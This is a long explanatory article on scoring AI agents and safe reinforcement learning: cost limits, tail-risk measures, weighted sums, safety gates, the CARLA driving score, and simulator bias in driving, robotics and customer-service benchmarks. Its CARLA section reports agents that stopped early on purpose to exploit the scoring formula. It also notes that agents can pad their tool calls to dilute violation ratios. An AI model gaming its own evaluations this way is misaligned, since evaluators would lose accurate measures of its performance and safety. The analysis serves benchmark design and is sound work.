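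In Ray and colleagues' experiments, PPO-Lagrangian finished training with 2.6% as much cost above the limit as ordinary PPO, which ignores costs. Its cost rate over the whole of training was 24.5% of PPO's, so the finished agents looked much safer than they had been during training. The finished agents also earned only 24% of PPO's reward.

CRAX's results show a similar contrast. When a simulated humanoid had to run without exceeding a speed limit, three of the four methods Tomilin and colleagues examined broke the cost limit during training, although all four finished within it. P3O learned fastest on average across the easiest tasks, but it also had the largest cumulative violation on all but one of them.

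### Average cost and the worst cases

A limit on expected cost treats frequent small harms and rare large ones alike. Suppose one agent incurs a cost of 20 in every run. Another incurs nothing in 98% of runs and 1,000 in the remaining 2%:

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per run | 20 | 20 |
| Share of runs with any cost | 100% | 2% |
| 95th percentile of cost | 20 | 0 |
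| Share of runs with a cost above 25 | 0% | 2% |
| Mean cost of the worst 5% of runs | 20 | 400 |

Both agents satisfy CRAX's limit of 25. The erratic one even looks better by the share of runs with any cost and by the 95th percentile, because its disasters all lie beyond that point. Ray and colleagues mention two kinds of limit that can tell them apart. A chance constraint limits the probability that a run's total cost reaches some threshold,

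$$P(C(\tau) \ge c^*) \le \delta.$$

With a threshold of 25 and $\delta = 1\%$, the steady agent passes and the erratic one fails. The other kind of constraint limits the conditional value at risk, which is the mean cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 5% in the table. Unlike the chance constraint, it also reflects how far the worst runs exceed the threshold. If the erratic agent's disasters cost 10,000 instead of 1,000, its chance of exceeding 25 would still be 2%, but the mean of its worst 5% would rise from 400 to 4,000.

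Which agent is worse depends on the situation. If the cost is money and a large company pays for all the runs, losing 1,000 once every fifty runs is equivalent to losing 20 on every run. But the erratic agent is much more dangerous if one person or small firm bears the whole loss from a bad run.

Tail measures need more data because they depend on few runs. With 128 evaluation runs, as in CRAX, there is an 8% chance that the erratic agent never has a disaster and every measure in the table is 0. Discarding bad results makes this problem worse. Leike and colleagues trained each algorithm with 20 random seeds and removed the worst-performing quarter to reduce noise, which is a poor choice for measuring how badly training can go wrong.

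Evaluators can also set a separate limit for each level of severity, because the constrained decision process can have several cost functions. Rabanser and colleagues point to aviation, where the permitted probability of a failure falls as its consequences become more serious. Regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Confirming that rate by testing alone would take about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure.

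## How can task reward and safety cost be combined in one score?

An evaluator who records harm separately from task success has at least two numbers for each agent, and the agent that does better on one often does worse on the other. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that 60% of the core benchmarks it covers measure only unsafe behaviour. This avoids the trade-off, but such benchmarks can't distinguish a safe agent from one that refuses every request. Anyone who has to rank agents or choose one must weigh success against harm.

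Suppose three agents each make 100 runs, and the evaluator records whether each run completed its task and whether it broke a safety rule:

| Agent | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Completed | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 2 | 8 | 90% | 38% |
| B | 70 | 2 | 26 | 2 | 72% | 4% |
| C | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 10% | 0% |

A is capable and reckless, while C hardly does anything. Each of the three comes first under some reasonable-looking rule:

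| Scoring rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion minus 0.25 × violation rate | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.10 | A |
| Completion minus 1 × violation rate | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.10 | B |
| Completion minus 20 × violation rate | −6.70 | −0.08 | 0.10 | C |
| Highest completion with violations in at most 2% of runs | Excluded | Excluded | 0.10 | C |
| No credit for a run with a violation | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | B |
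| Half credit for an unsafe success | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.10 | A |

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum subtracts a penalty for harm from the expected return:

$$S = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[C].$$

In the example, $J$ is the completion rate and $\mathbb{E}[C]$ is the share of runs with a violation, so $\lambda$ is the number of additional completed tasks needed to offset one more run with a violation. One more completed task offsets four such runs at $\lambda = 0.25$, but it takes 20 more completed tasks to offset one such run at $\lambda = 20$.

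It helps to find the values of $\lambda$ at which the highest-scoring agent changes. A completes 18 more tasks than B and has 34 more runs with a violation, so the two tie at $\lambda = 18/34 \approx 0.53$. B and C tie at $\lambda = 62/4 = 15.5$. B therefore scores highest for any $\lambda$ between 0.53 and 15.5, so an evaluator can choose B knowing only that a violation is worse than one unfinished task and not as bad as fifteen.

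*AgentCanary*, the security benchmark whose tests can span several sessions, uses a weighted sum of three scores: whether the agent avoided the harmful outcome, whether it recognised the risk, and whether it did the user's legitimate task. The weights add up to 1, with the largest on avoiding harm, and a score that doesn't apply to a task gets zero weight. Because this method adds points for safety rather than subtracting them for harm, an agent that does nothing would normally still earn the points for avoiding harm, the largest share of the total.

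Researchers also use weighted sums to train agents that have to stay within a cost limit. As Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, explain, the usual method gives the agent the reward $r - \lambda c$ at each step and adjusts $\lambda$ after each run:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(C(\tau) - b)\bigr).$$

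Here $b$ is the permitted cost and $\alpha$ is the size of the adjustment. The penalty weight rises after a run that exceeds the limit and falls after one that stays below it. The designer only has to choose the limit, and training finds the weight that enforces it.

### The best reward within a limit

Evaluators can also apply the limit directly, as in CRAX, and rank only the agents that stay within it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this for agents that learn from recorded runs instead of by acting. Their 38 tasks have very different scales, so they first normalise both quantities:

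$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R_\pi - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C_\pi + \epsilon}{\kappa + \epsilon}.$$

$R_\pi$ and $C_\pi$ are the agent's return and total cost, $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns on record for the task, and $\kappa$ is the cost limit. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when the limit is 0. An agent counts as safe if its normalised cost is below 1.

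This rule ignores harm below the limit and gives no credit for reward to agents that exceed it, so tiny differences in cost can decide the ranking. In the main results, on 15 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the method CDT had an average reward of 0.48 and a cost of 1.01, just over the limit, so it counts as unsafe. BC-Safe, which imitates only safe recorded runs, had a reward of 0.27 and a cost of 0.60, and was the only one of the seven methods below the limit. In a driving simulator, BCQ-Lag had a reward of 0.51 and a cost of 1.01, while CPQ had a reward of −0.06, less than the worst recorded return, and a cost of 0.05. The rule ranks CPQ higher, although another set of runs could easily bring a cost of 1.01 below the limit.

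Liu and colleagues test every method at three cost limits and average the results, so that a method can't do well just because one limit suits it. But the average can hide a breach. Normalised costs of 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0 average 0.83, which counts as safe, although the agent incurred twice the permitted cost at one limit.

Random variation also matters for the 2% limit in the three-agent example. If B's true violation rate were exactly 2%, it would still have four or more violations in about 14% of 100-run tests. C's 100 clean runs rule out only violation rates above about 3%, so they don't show that C meets the limit.

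If the limit applies to the average, a user can do better than C alone by tossing a coin to assign each task to B or C. This would complete 41% of tasks, four times as many as C alone, with violations in 2% of runs. Such mixing is easier to accept when one company bears all the losses than when each run affects a different patient.

### Safety gates

A gate gives a run no credit if it contains any violation. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that handle email, calendars and similar services, scores each run as

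$$\text{score} = s_{\text{safety}} \times (0.8\, s_{\text{completion}} + 0.2\, s_{\text{robustness}}),$$

where $s_{\text{safety}}$ is 0 after any violation and robustness reflects how well the agent recovers from faults. The benchmark deliberately treats minor and severe violations alike, on the grounds that an agent that takes one forbidden irreversible action "is not partially deployable". That argument fits an email to the wrong person better than it fits another of the benchmark's examples, closing a support ticket too early, which someone can usually reopen. The gate also has nothing to act on in most of the benchmark, since only 86 of the 300 tasks have safety rules.

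Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawEnvKit*, applied the same formula to 1,040 automatically generated tasks, each with at least one safety check. They ran one language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in nine harnesses. Three of them show how the gate works:

| Harness | Runs without a violation | Completion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoClaw | 87.5% | 74.2% | 69.0 |
| Claude Code | 94.7% | 64.1% | 67.0 |
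| OpenClaw | 93.8% | 61.3% | 64.2 |

NemoClaw has the highest score of the nine but also the lowest safety rate. It broke a rule in 12.5% of its runs, more than twice as often as Claude Code. The gate removes credit only for those runs, so an agent can make up for frequent violations by completing more tasks in its other runs. Without the gate, NemoClaw would have scored 79 and Claude Code 71. The gate shrinks that lead from 8 points to 2. Every harness also recovered from all the faults that Li and colleagues injected, so the robustness term adds a flat 0.2 to each safe run, even if the agent completed none of the task.

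The most common gate is a safe success rate, the share of runs that achieve every goal without a violation. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main measure for language models that assist a pilot in an emergency. The benchmark simulates the cockpits of two small aircraft, with 73 tasks and 259 safety constraints taken from the aircraft's handbooks. A violation still counts if the model later restores the correct setting. Each of 12 models attempted every task three times, and the best, GPT-5.6-sol, had a safe success rate of 72.6%.

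Two other models had almost the same rate, 59.4% and 58.9%. Converting the published rates into counts out of 219 runs shows how different they were:

| | gemini-3.5-flash | qwen3.7-max |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 130 | 129 |
| Safe but incomplete | 88 | 69 |
| At least one violation | 1 | 21 |

The gate does not distinguish safe failures from unsafe ones, because a failed run scores 0 with or without a violation. Of the 2,628 runs, 296 contained a violation, and 276 of those had also failed to complete the task. The gate therefore changed only 20 results, and removing it would have raised the overall success rate from 39.0% to 39.7%.

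This is why Yuan and colleagues also publish the share of runs that were safe but incomplete, which ranged from 25% to 68%. An agent with a high share needs to become more capable, while one whose failures include violations also needs to become safer. In a real emergency, though, leaving a procedure unfinished can itself be dangerous. Two thirds of all failed runs had at least achieved the goals that Yuan and colleagues classed as critical.

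In the three-agent example, B ranks first under the gate, with 70 safe successes to A's 60, because unsafe successes earn no credit. If each unsafe success earns a fraction $q$ of full credit, A scores $0.60 + 0.30q$ and B scores $0.70 + 0.02q$, so A scores higher than B once $q$ exceeds about 0.36. A's eight unsafe failures don't affect the comparison at any value of $q$.

*GroundEval* (2026) uses a graded penalty based on $v$, the share of an agent's tool calls that break a rule. The score falls to a quarter at 50% violations, and the benchmark treats an agent at 75% as effectively disqualified. Multiplying the score by $(1-v)^2$ has this effect. A graded penalty is more forgiving than a gate when violations are rare, but an agent can lower $v$, and so raise its score, by making extra harmless calls. With the $(1-v)^2$ factor, one violation in two calls leaves 25% of the score, while one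 violation in 20 calls leaves 90%.

### Counting safe goals

Girstl and colleagues propose a measure that applies a cost limit to each run:

$$\text{safe goal count} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{run } i \text{ reaches the goal and } C_j(\tau_i) \le b_j \text{ for every } j\bigr].$$

When every limit $b_j$ is 0, this is the number of safe successes. In their experiments, a simulated agent crosses rooms to reach a goal, and each step on a forbidden cell adds 1 to the safety cost, with a limit of 5 per run. They argue that the count is easier to interpret than separate figures for reward and cost, because it is usually unclear how much extra cost a higher reward would justify. The count also stays comparable when the environment changes. If a new obstacle makes the safe path longer, the best possible reward falls, but reaching the goal safely still counts as one success.

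However, the count contains a judgement about cost. A run with a cost of 5 counts the same as one with no cost, and, as with a chance constraint, how far a run exceeds the limit makes no difference. Girstl and colleagues see this robustness to extreme values as an advantage, which is reasonable for comparing learning methods in a simulator.

Counting over a fixed number of steps also rewards speed. Suppose A's runs take half as many steps as B's. While B completes 100 runs with 70 safe successes, A completes 200 with 120 safe successes and 76 violations, so A now scores higher. Dividing by the number of runs removes this effect, as in the safe goal rate that Girstl and colleagues also report. By that measure, existing methods reached over 80% in a single room, ahead of the researchers' own method, SafeDSR, at around 70%. Only SafeDSR exceeded 60% with two rooms and 30% with three, although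 the researchers had tuned it for the study and left most of the other methods at default settings.

### The CARLA driving score

The CARLA Leaderboard is a public competition for driving agents in the CARLA simulator. Its organisers chose a penalty for each kind of violation and multiplied the penalties together. In the CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the score for a route is

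$$\text{DS} = R \times P, \qquad P = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j},$$

where $R$ is the percentage of the route that the car completed and $n_j$ is the number of violations of kind $j$. The factor $p_j$ is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign.

These factors determine how heavily each violation counts, although nobody reading a final score would notice them. Running three stop signs multiplies the score by 0.51, about the same as hitting a pedestrian. An agent that completes a route but hits one pedestrian earns 50 points, the same as an agent that drives half the route without a violation and then stops.

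The comparison with a half-finished route points to a larger flaw. Suppose a car commits violations at random, at an average rate of $r$ per kilometre, and each multiplies its score by $p$. If it stops after $x$ kilometres of a route of length $L$, the number of violations $N$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $rx$. Since $\mathbb{E}[p^N] = e^{-r(1-p)x}$, its expected score, as a fraction of the maximum, is

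$$\frac{x}{L}\, e^{-r(1-p)x}.$$

Driving further raises the first factor in proportion to the distance, while the second shrinks exponentially. The product peaks at

$$x^* = \frac{1}{r(1-p)}.$$

The competition's 20 validation routes average 12.39 km. A car that hits one vehicle per kilometre has $r = 1$ and $p = 0.6$, so it maximizes its expected score by stopping after 2.5 km. Its average score is then about 7.4 out of 100, compared with about 0.7 if it finishes the route. Stopping early raises the expected score whenever the car would average more than $1/(1-p) = 2.5$ collisions over the full route, and in 2024 even the leading agents averaged far more than that.

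Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CarLLaVA*, noticed this and made use of it. Their agent tracked how far it had driven and stopped for good after a set distance, once it was steering straight, so that it wouldn't be hit while standing in a junction. Its official score depended heavily on that distance:

| Stopping distance | Driving score |
|---|---|
| 1.3 km | 3.93 |
| 1.8 km | 4.49 |
| 2.1 km | 6.87 |
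| 2.4 km | 6.35 |

The agent won the 2024 competition for cars that drive without a detailed map, scoring 6.87 against the runner-up's 5.18. If it had stopped at 1.8 km, it would have scored 4.49 and finished behind the runner-up. Part of the variation is chance, since three submissions that stopped at 2.1 km scored between 5.3 and 6.8. Their average was almost the same as the result for stopping at 2.4 km.

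Later that year, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) worked out the incentive to stop early mathematically in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*. For their own agent, TF++, they calculated a best stopping distance of 1.18 km and used 1.5 km in practice. (They replaced the random number of violations with its average, which makes the best distance somewhat shorter than in the formula above.) On the validation routes, TF++ completed 68.5% of the distance and scored 0.96 when they let it drive on, but completed 11.5% and scored 5.10 when they made it stop early. Every good entry in the competition had completed at most about 18% of its routes, so they concluded that all of them were stopping early in some way.

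### Two repairs

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a normalised driving score that penalises violations per kilometre instead of per route:

$$\widehat{\text{DS}} = R \times I, \qquad I = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j/d},$$

where $d$ is the distance driven in kilometres. If the rate of violations stays constant, $I$ stays roughly constant too, and the score grows with $R$. Because the change raises everyone's scores, they also made the penalties harsher, for example 0.12 instead of 0.60 for hitting a vehicle. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, adopted the normalised score for the validation routes and kept the official one for shorter routes, where few violations accumulate.

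The organisers chose a different repair. Announcing version 2.1 for March 2025, the CARLA Leaderboard acknowledged that participants had been looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their agents. The CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replace the product of penalties with

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle, 0.60 for a fixed object, 0.40 for a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. For the car that hits one vehicle per kilometre, the expected scores under the three formulas are:

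| Formula | Stops at 2.5 km | Finishes 12.39 km |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
| Normalised, with the harsher penalty | 4.8 | 14.2 |
| Version 2.1 | 8.8 | 11.1 |

Under version 2.1, an agent can no longer gain by deciding in advance to stop after a fixed distance. If violations came at exactly the average rate, the score would be $(x/L)/(1 + crx)$, which keeps rising with $x$. When violations are random, the expected score also keeps rising, as long as no coefficient exceeds 1. The coefficient for pedestrians is exactly 1, and a higher one would have brought back the incentive to stop early on long routes.

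The organisers say that early stopping will no longer be a valid strategy, but an agent that keeps count of its own violations can still gain a little. Suppose it has driven $x$ kilometres with $n$ violations, all with coefficient $c$. Driving slightly further adds to the completed distance but risks another violation, which would lower the credit for everything driven so far. The risk outweighs the gain once

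$$rx > n + 1 + \frac{1}{c}.$$

For the car in the example, this happens after 2.4 km without a collision. If it reaches 3 km without one, stopping gives it 24 points, while driving to the end would give it 14 on average. The car rarely gets that far without a collision, so stopping whenever the inequality holds raises its average score only from 11.1 to about 12.0. If a car would average fewer than about 2.4 vehicle collisions over the whole route, stopping early never raises its average score.

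Version 2.1 also penalises frequent collisions much less. A car that finishes a route with ten vehicle collisions scores 12.5, compared with 0.6 under version 2.0. The organisers advise against comparing scores between the versions, which makes much of the earlier literature hard to use. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues, 2026) tested its agents with the new formula and without early stopping, because earlier published scores for the leading agents relied on the flawed formula. The tests had to use the validation routes because the official test server was inactive.

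### Averages of products

The organisers calculate a driving score for each route and then average the scores, so readers who try to check the result by multiplying the published average completion by the published average penalty will usually get the wrong answer. Suppose an agent completes all of one route but commits enough violations to reduce its penalty factor to 0.1, then gets stuck after 10% of another route without any violations. It scores 10 on both routes, so its average score is 10. But its average completion is 55% and its average penalty factor is 0.55, and multiplying them gives about 30.

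The difference between the two calculations is the covariance of completion and penalty across routes:

$$\mathbb{E}[RP] = \mathbb{E}[R]\,\mathbb{E}[P] + \operatorname{Cov}(R, P).$$

The covariance is usually negative for a driver that makes many mistakes, because it commits more violations the further it drives. When TF++ drove without stopping early, its average completion was 68.5% and its average factor was 0.04. Their product is about 2.7, almost three times its actual score of 0.96.

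Averaging the products is the better choice because a user needs task success and safety in the same run. However, the combined score can't be calculated from separate averages. A's 90% completion rate and 38% violation rate show only that between 52% and 62% of its runs were safe successes. For B, the range is 68% to 72%. These ranges don't overlap, so B would score higher under a gate. If they did overlap, the reader would need the results of individual runs to compare the agents.

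### Trade-off curves

An evaluator can also keep the two numbers separate and plot them, with cost on one axis and reward on the other. Liu and colleagues use such plots to show which combinations of reward and cost appear in their recorded runs. An agent is dominated if another does at least as well on both measures and better on one. A fourth agent with 70% completion and violations in 10% of runs would be dominated by B, so these two measures would give no reason to choose it over B. None of A, B and C dominates another, so together they form the trade-off curve.

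The slope between neighbouring agents on the curve is the value of $\lambda$ at which the agent with the highest weighted sum changes. B completes 62 more tasks than C and has 4 more runs with a violation, so the slope between them is 15.5. A completes 18 more tasks than B and has 34 more runs with a violation, so the slope is 0.53.

A weighted sum can fail to select an agent that a limit on violations would select. An agent with 75% completion and violations in 20% of runs isn't dominated, but no value of $\lambda$ makes it the winner, because A beats it whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.83 and B beats it whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.19. It would come first if violations were limited to 25% of runs.

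One agent can produce a whole curve if the evaluator can adjust how cautious the agent is. Liu and colleagues train each method with three cost limits, and the developer of a language-model agent could vary how readily it asks the user for confirmation. Comparing a new version with the old curve then shows whether it is better or has only moved to another point on that curve, with more success but also more harm.

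### Should evaluators publish a single score?

Those in favour can point out that a competition needs a ranking and a training algorithm needs one number to increase. They can also argue that choosing between agents requires a value judgement even without a combined score. Someone who uses A instead of B has treated a violation as less important than 0.53 completed tasks, whether or not they wrote that down. Publishing a formula at least lets others criticise that judgement.

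The argument from training is the weakest of these. A method that adjusts $\lambda$ to meet a limit needs a combined number internally, but the evaluator doesn't have to report it. The argument about decisions is right that somebody has to choose a weight for safety cost, but it doesn't follow that the evaluator should. A company whose agent sorts old files and a hospital whose agent orders medicines will give mistakes very different weights. If the evaluator publishes the weight at which the preferred agent changes, both can use the same results.

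Critics of single scores object that the weights are hard to see and can decide the ranking. *DriveMLM* (2023) reports that in CARLA, ThinkTwice had a better driving score than Interfuser but drove fewer miles per intervention, because it often crossed the stop line, which CARLA barely penalises. In Koran and colleagues' tests, the version of their agent trained from scratch completed more of its routes than the fine-tuned version (46% against 42%) and had slightly fewer collisions per kilometre. It still scored lower (4.88 against 5.07) because it committed more violations of other kinds. Which version drives better depends on how bad those violations are compared with a collision.

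An evaluator can test how much a ranking depends on the weights and formula by recalculating it with other choices. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, multiplies the harmonic mean of four skills by penalties for misuse and lack of integrity. It then recalculates the ranking under 11 other formulas, for example with an ordinary average, without one of the penalties, or with the misuse penalty doubled or subtracted instead of multiplied. It reports how closely each new ranking matches the original and how far any agent moves. The ranking in the three-agent example would change under such a test.

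The other main objection is that a single score lets an agent offset harm with task success, as NemoClaw did despite a gate meant to prevent this. The risk formula of Rabanser and colleagues has a similar problem, since it can rate frequent minor harm the same as rare severe harm. The best answer is to apply a limit to the agent as a whole before calculating any score. An evaluator could exclude every agent that exceeds a strict limit on severe violations, then rank the rest by a weighted sum that subtracts a penalty only for minor violations.

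Any formula also needs testing against agents that try to score well without doing the job. *DMAIC-Bench* and *AeroCopilotBench* both check that a do-nothing agent scores 0 and a reference solution gets full marks. CARLA's old formula would have passed both checks, since a parked car scores 0 and a perfect drive scores 100. To expose its flaw, the organisers would have had to run an ordinary, error-prone agent twice, once to the end of the route and once with an early stop.

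Whatever score evaluators choose, they should also publish the number of safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures. With those four counts, a reader can recalculate every score in the three-agent example and apply a different safety penalty. The counts don't record how severe the violations were or how many occurred in each run, so benchmarks with graded harm need a separate set of counts for each level of severity.

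## What can make the score wrong even with enough independent runs?

Repeating a test reduces random error but not bias. Suppose that the average score over an unlimited number of runs would still differ from the agent's performance in real use by $b$. The expected squared error of the average over $n$ independent runs is then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat J - J)^2\bigr] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

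where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single run's score. Only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Running more simulated conversations would make an evaluator more confident in the higher figure without bringing it closer to the result with people. After 25 conversations, the 95% interval around 77.8% would be about 61–94%, which includes 63.6%, but after 1,000 it would narrow to about 75–80%, which doesn't.

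### Simulated traffic

A simulator replaces the real environment's response probabilities $E$ with its own. A driving simulator, for example, also sets how other road users move. If it replays their recorded movements, a car behind the tested car keeps its recorded speed even when the tested car brakes earlier than the original human driver did, and the two may collide. Caesar and colleagues cite earlier work in which unresponsive traffic caused the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation.

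nuPlan's reacting vehicles avoid some of these collisions by using IDM, the rule for following the car ahead at a safe distance. But they only speed up or slow down along the centre of their lane and never steer around anything. Pedestrians and cyclists don't react at all, because *Towards learning-based planning* considers their behaviour too hard to model.

*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the rule with a learned model of how drivers react. Its scores, out of 100, show how much the choice matters:

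| Driver | Ordinary scenes, rule-based traffic | Ordinary scenes, learned traffic | Hard scenes, rule-based traffic | Hard scenes, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human's recorded drive | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| IDM | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |

The human drove in real traffic, so the drive's low score with rule-based traffic probably reflects the traffic more than the driver. The learned traffic also widens Diffusion-Planner's lead over IDM from 11 to 18 points on ordinary scenes. The wider lead may reflect a new bias, since learned traffic may favour a learned planner, much as rule-based traffic could favour IDM.

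Hagedorn and colleagues tried a different learned model in 2025 and found that rule-based traffic makes planners look too good, according to *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026). Diffusion-Planner's scores in nuPlan-R moved in the opposite direction. The same paper attributes such shifts partly to scoring rules that compare the car's path with the human's recorded drive. When the traffic reacts, the human's path may no longer make sense, but a planner still loses points for leaving it.

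Some benchmarks use replayed traffic on purpose. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 15 real junctions in CARLA and replayed 800 recorded traffic scenes in them. They argue that existing models of reacting drivers are unstable at busy junctions and lack good criteria for judging their realism. Replay is reasonable as long as the tested car stays close to the path of the car it replaced. Testing a planner with both replayed and reactive traffic at least shows how much the score depends on the choice. In *CaRL* (2025), a planner trained by reinforcement learning scored 91.3 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with reactive IDM traffic, whereas planners that imitate humans had difficulty with the change.

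### Simulated robots

Robotics researchers can check a simulator by running the same policies on a real robot. *X2Real* (2026), *SimFoundry* (2026) and *WorldComposer* (2026) did this with virtual scenes, and *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) with objects that bend and deform. *RoboWorld* (2026) used a neural network that predicts what the robot would observe next. They report these correlations between simulated and real results:

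| Study | What varied | Correlation | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboWorld* | Eight policies | 0.99 | – |
| *X2Real* | General tasks, one policy | 0.96 | – |
| *X2Real* | All tasks, including three precision tasks | 0.74 | One task: 70% real, 0% simulated |
| *WorldComposer* | Four policies, three tasks, several levels of difficulty | 0.91 | Close to equal |
| *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation* | Versions of policies | At least 0.90 | – |
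| *SimFoundry* | Three policies storing a marker | 0.92 | 32–60% real, 0–20% simulated |
| *SimFoundry* | Three policies stacking dishes | 0.88 | 40–100% real, 0–64% simulated |

These correlations don't all measure the same thing. X2Real's compares tasks for a single policy, so it shows that tasks that are hard in reality tend to be hard in the simulator, but not whether the better of two policies would score higher there. RoboWorld's compares eight policies, which is enough to make a correlation of 0.99 impressive.

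A high correlation means much less with only three policies. Two unrelated sets of three normally distributed scores would have a correlation of 0.88 or more about 16% of the time. In SimFoundry's dish-stacking task, two policies both succeeded in every run on the real robot, but in simulation one succeeded in 34% of runs and the other in 64%.

A correlation also doesn't show whether simulated scores are too high or too low. A simulator that halved every real success rate would still have a correlation of 1. There is no standard correction, because some simulators underestimate success and others overestimate it. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in all but one case. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), scores were slightly higher in the simulator.

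Part of any gap between simulated and real success rates may come from the real tests, which are usually small. *PolaRiS* (2025) runs each policy 20 times in each real environment, which gives a standard error of 11 percentage points for a policy that succeeds half the time. Two success rates can also be similar even though the robot behaves differently. X2Real's policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real runs and 80% of simulated ones, but it did so in different ways in the two settings. That difference matters if the evaluator also wants to measure damage along the way.

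### Simulated customers

Dialogue benchmarks such as τ-bench have a language model play the customer. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared the results with those from 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose models as the customer than it did with people.

Simulated customers were easier to deal with than people. 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulators also tended to supply more of their details at once, so the agent seldom had to work out what was missing. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specially to imitate people than it did with actual people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions rather than to greater realism.

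The score also depends on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

They then had people do 18 of these tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. They had set the levels by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs, from 0% to 100%. The agent's average success rate was 50% in simulation and 45.2% with participants in the United States. These averages differ by only 4.8 points, but within each level the two rates differed by 15.1 points on average. On tasks where the agent never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on tasks where it succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with 39.0%.

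The first of these differences is partly an artefact. A task that the agent solves 20% of the time has a 33% chance of producing no successes in five runs, so some tasks at the lowest level were easier than they looked. The same effect can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, because the average over all the retail tasks was about 68%, and results from repeated runs would tend to rise towards that average.

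Simulators also represent some groups of people worse than others. Among the American participants, the average gap between simulated and actual results was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4%) than with the first (50.6%). A single simulated success rate does not show either difference.

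An evaluator can use a few real runs to correct many simulated ones. Suppose $m$ tasks have both a real result $R_i$ and a simulated result $S_i$, and the simulated average over $N$ other tasks is $\bar S$. Then

$$\hat J = \bar S + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(R_i - S_i), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat J) = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(R-S)}{m}.$$

One can correct a score from a large set of simulated conversations by subtracting the gap between simulated and human results on a smaller set of tasks run both ways. This removes the simulator's bias if both sets of tasks are random draws from the same population, but it reduces the number of human conversations needed only if the simulator predicts the results of individual tasks. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated conversations and 100 tasks run both ways, on which the agent succeeds 78 times with the simulator and 63 times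 with people. If the two results differ on only 15 of the 100 tasks, the standard error is 3.8 points, compared with 4.8 from the 100 human conversations alone. If they differ on 25, the standard error is 4.9 points, so adding the simulator does not improve the estimate.

Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain.

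### When the scorer reads the wrong state

Even with real customers, the scorer can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues asked their participants whether the agent had succeeded. The participants said it had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic scorer had marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes. The scorer passed 63.6% of the conversations, so the participants' judgments differed from its results in almost half of them. Neither measure can replace the other, and people aren't always the better judges, since a customer may be delighted with a refund that the shop's rules forbid.

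That disagreement is about what should count as success. An October 2026 audit of τ-bench described a plainer fault, in which the scorer checked the wrong database. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) explains how this happens. The scorer is supposed to compare the database the agent left with the one a reference solution would produce. To get the second one, it resets the database and runs the reference solution, but it never restores the agent's version.

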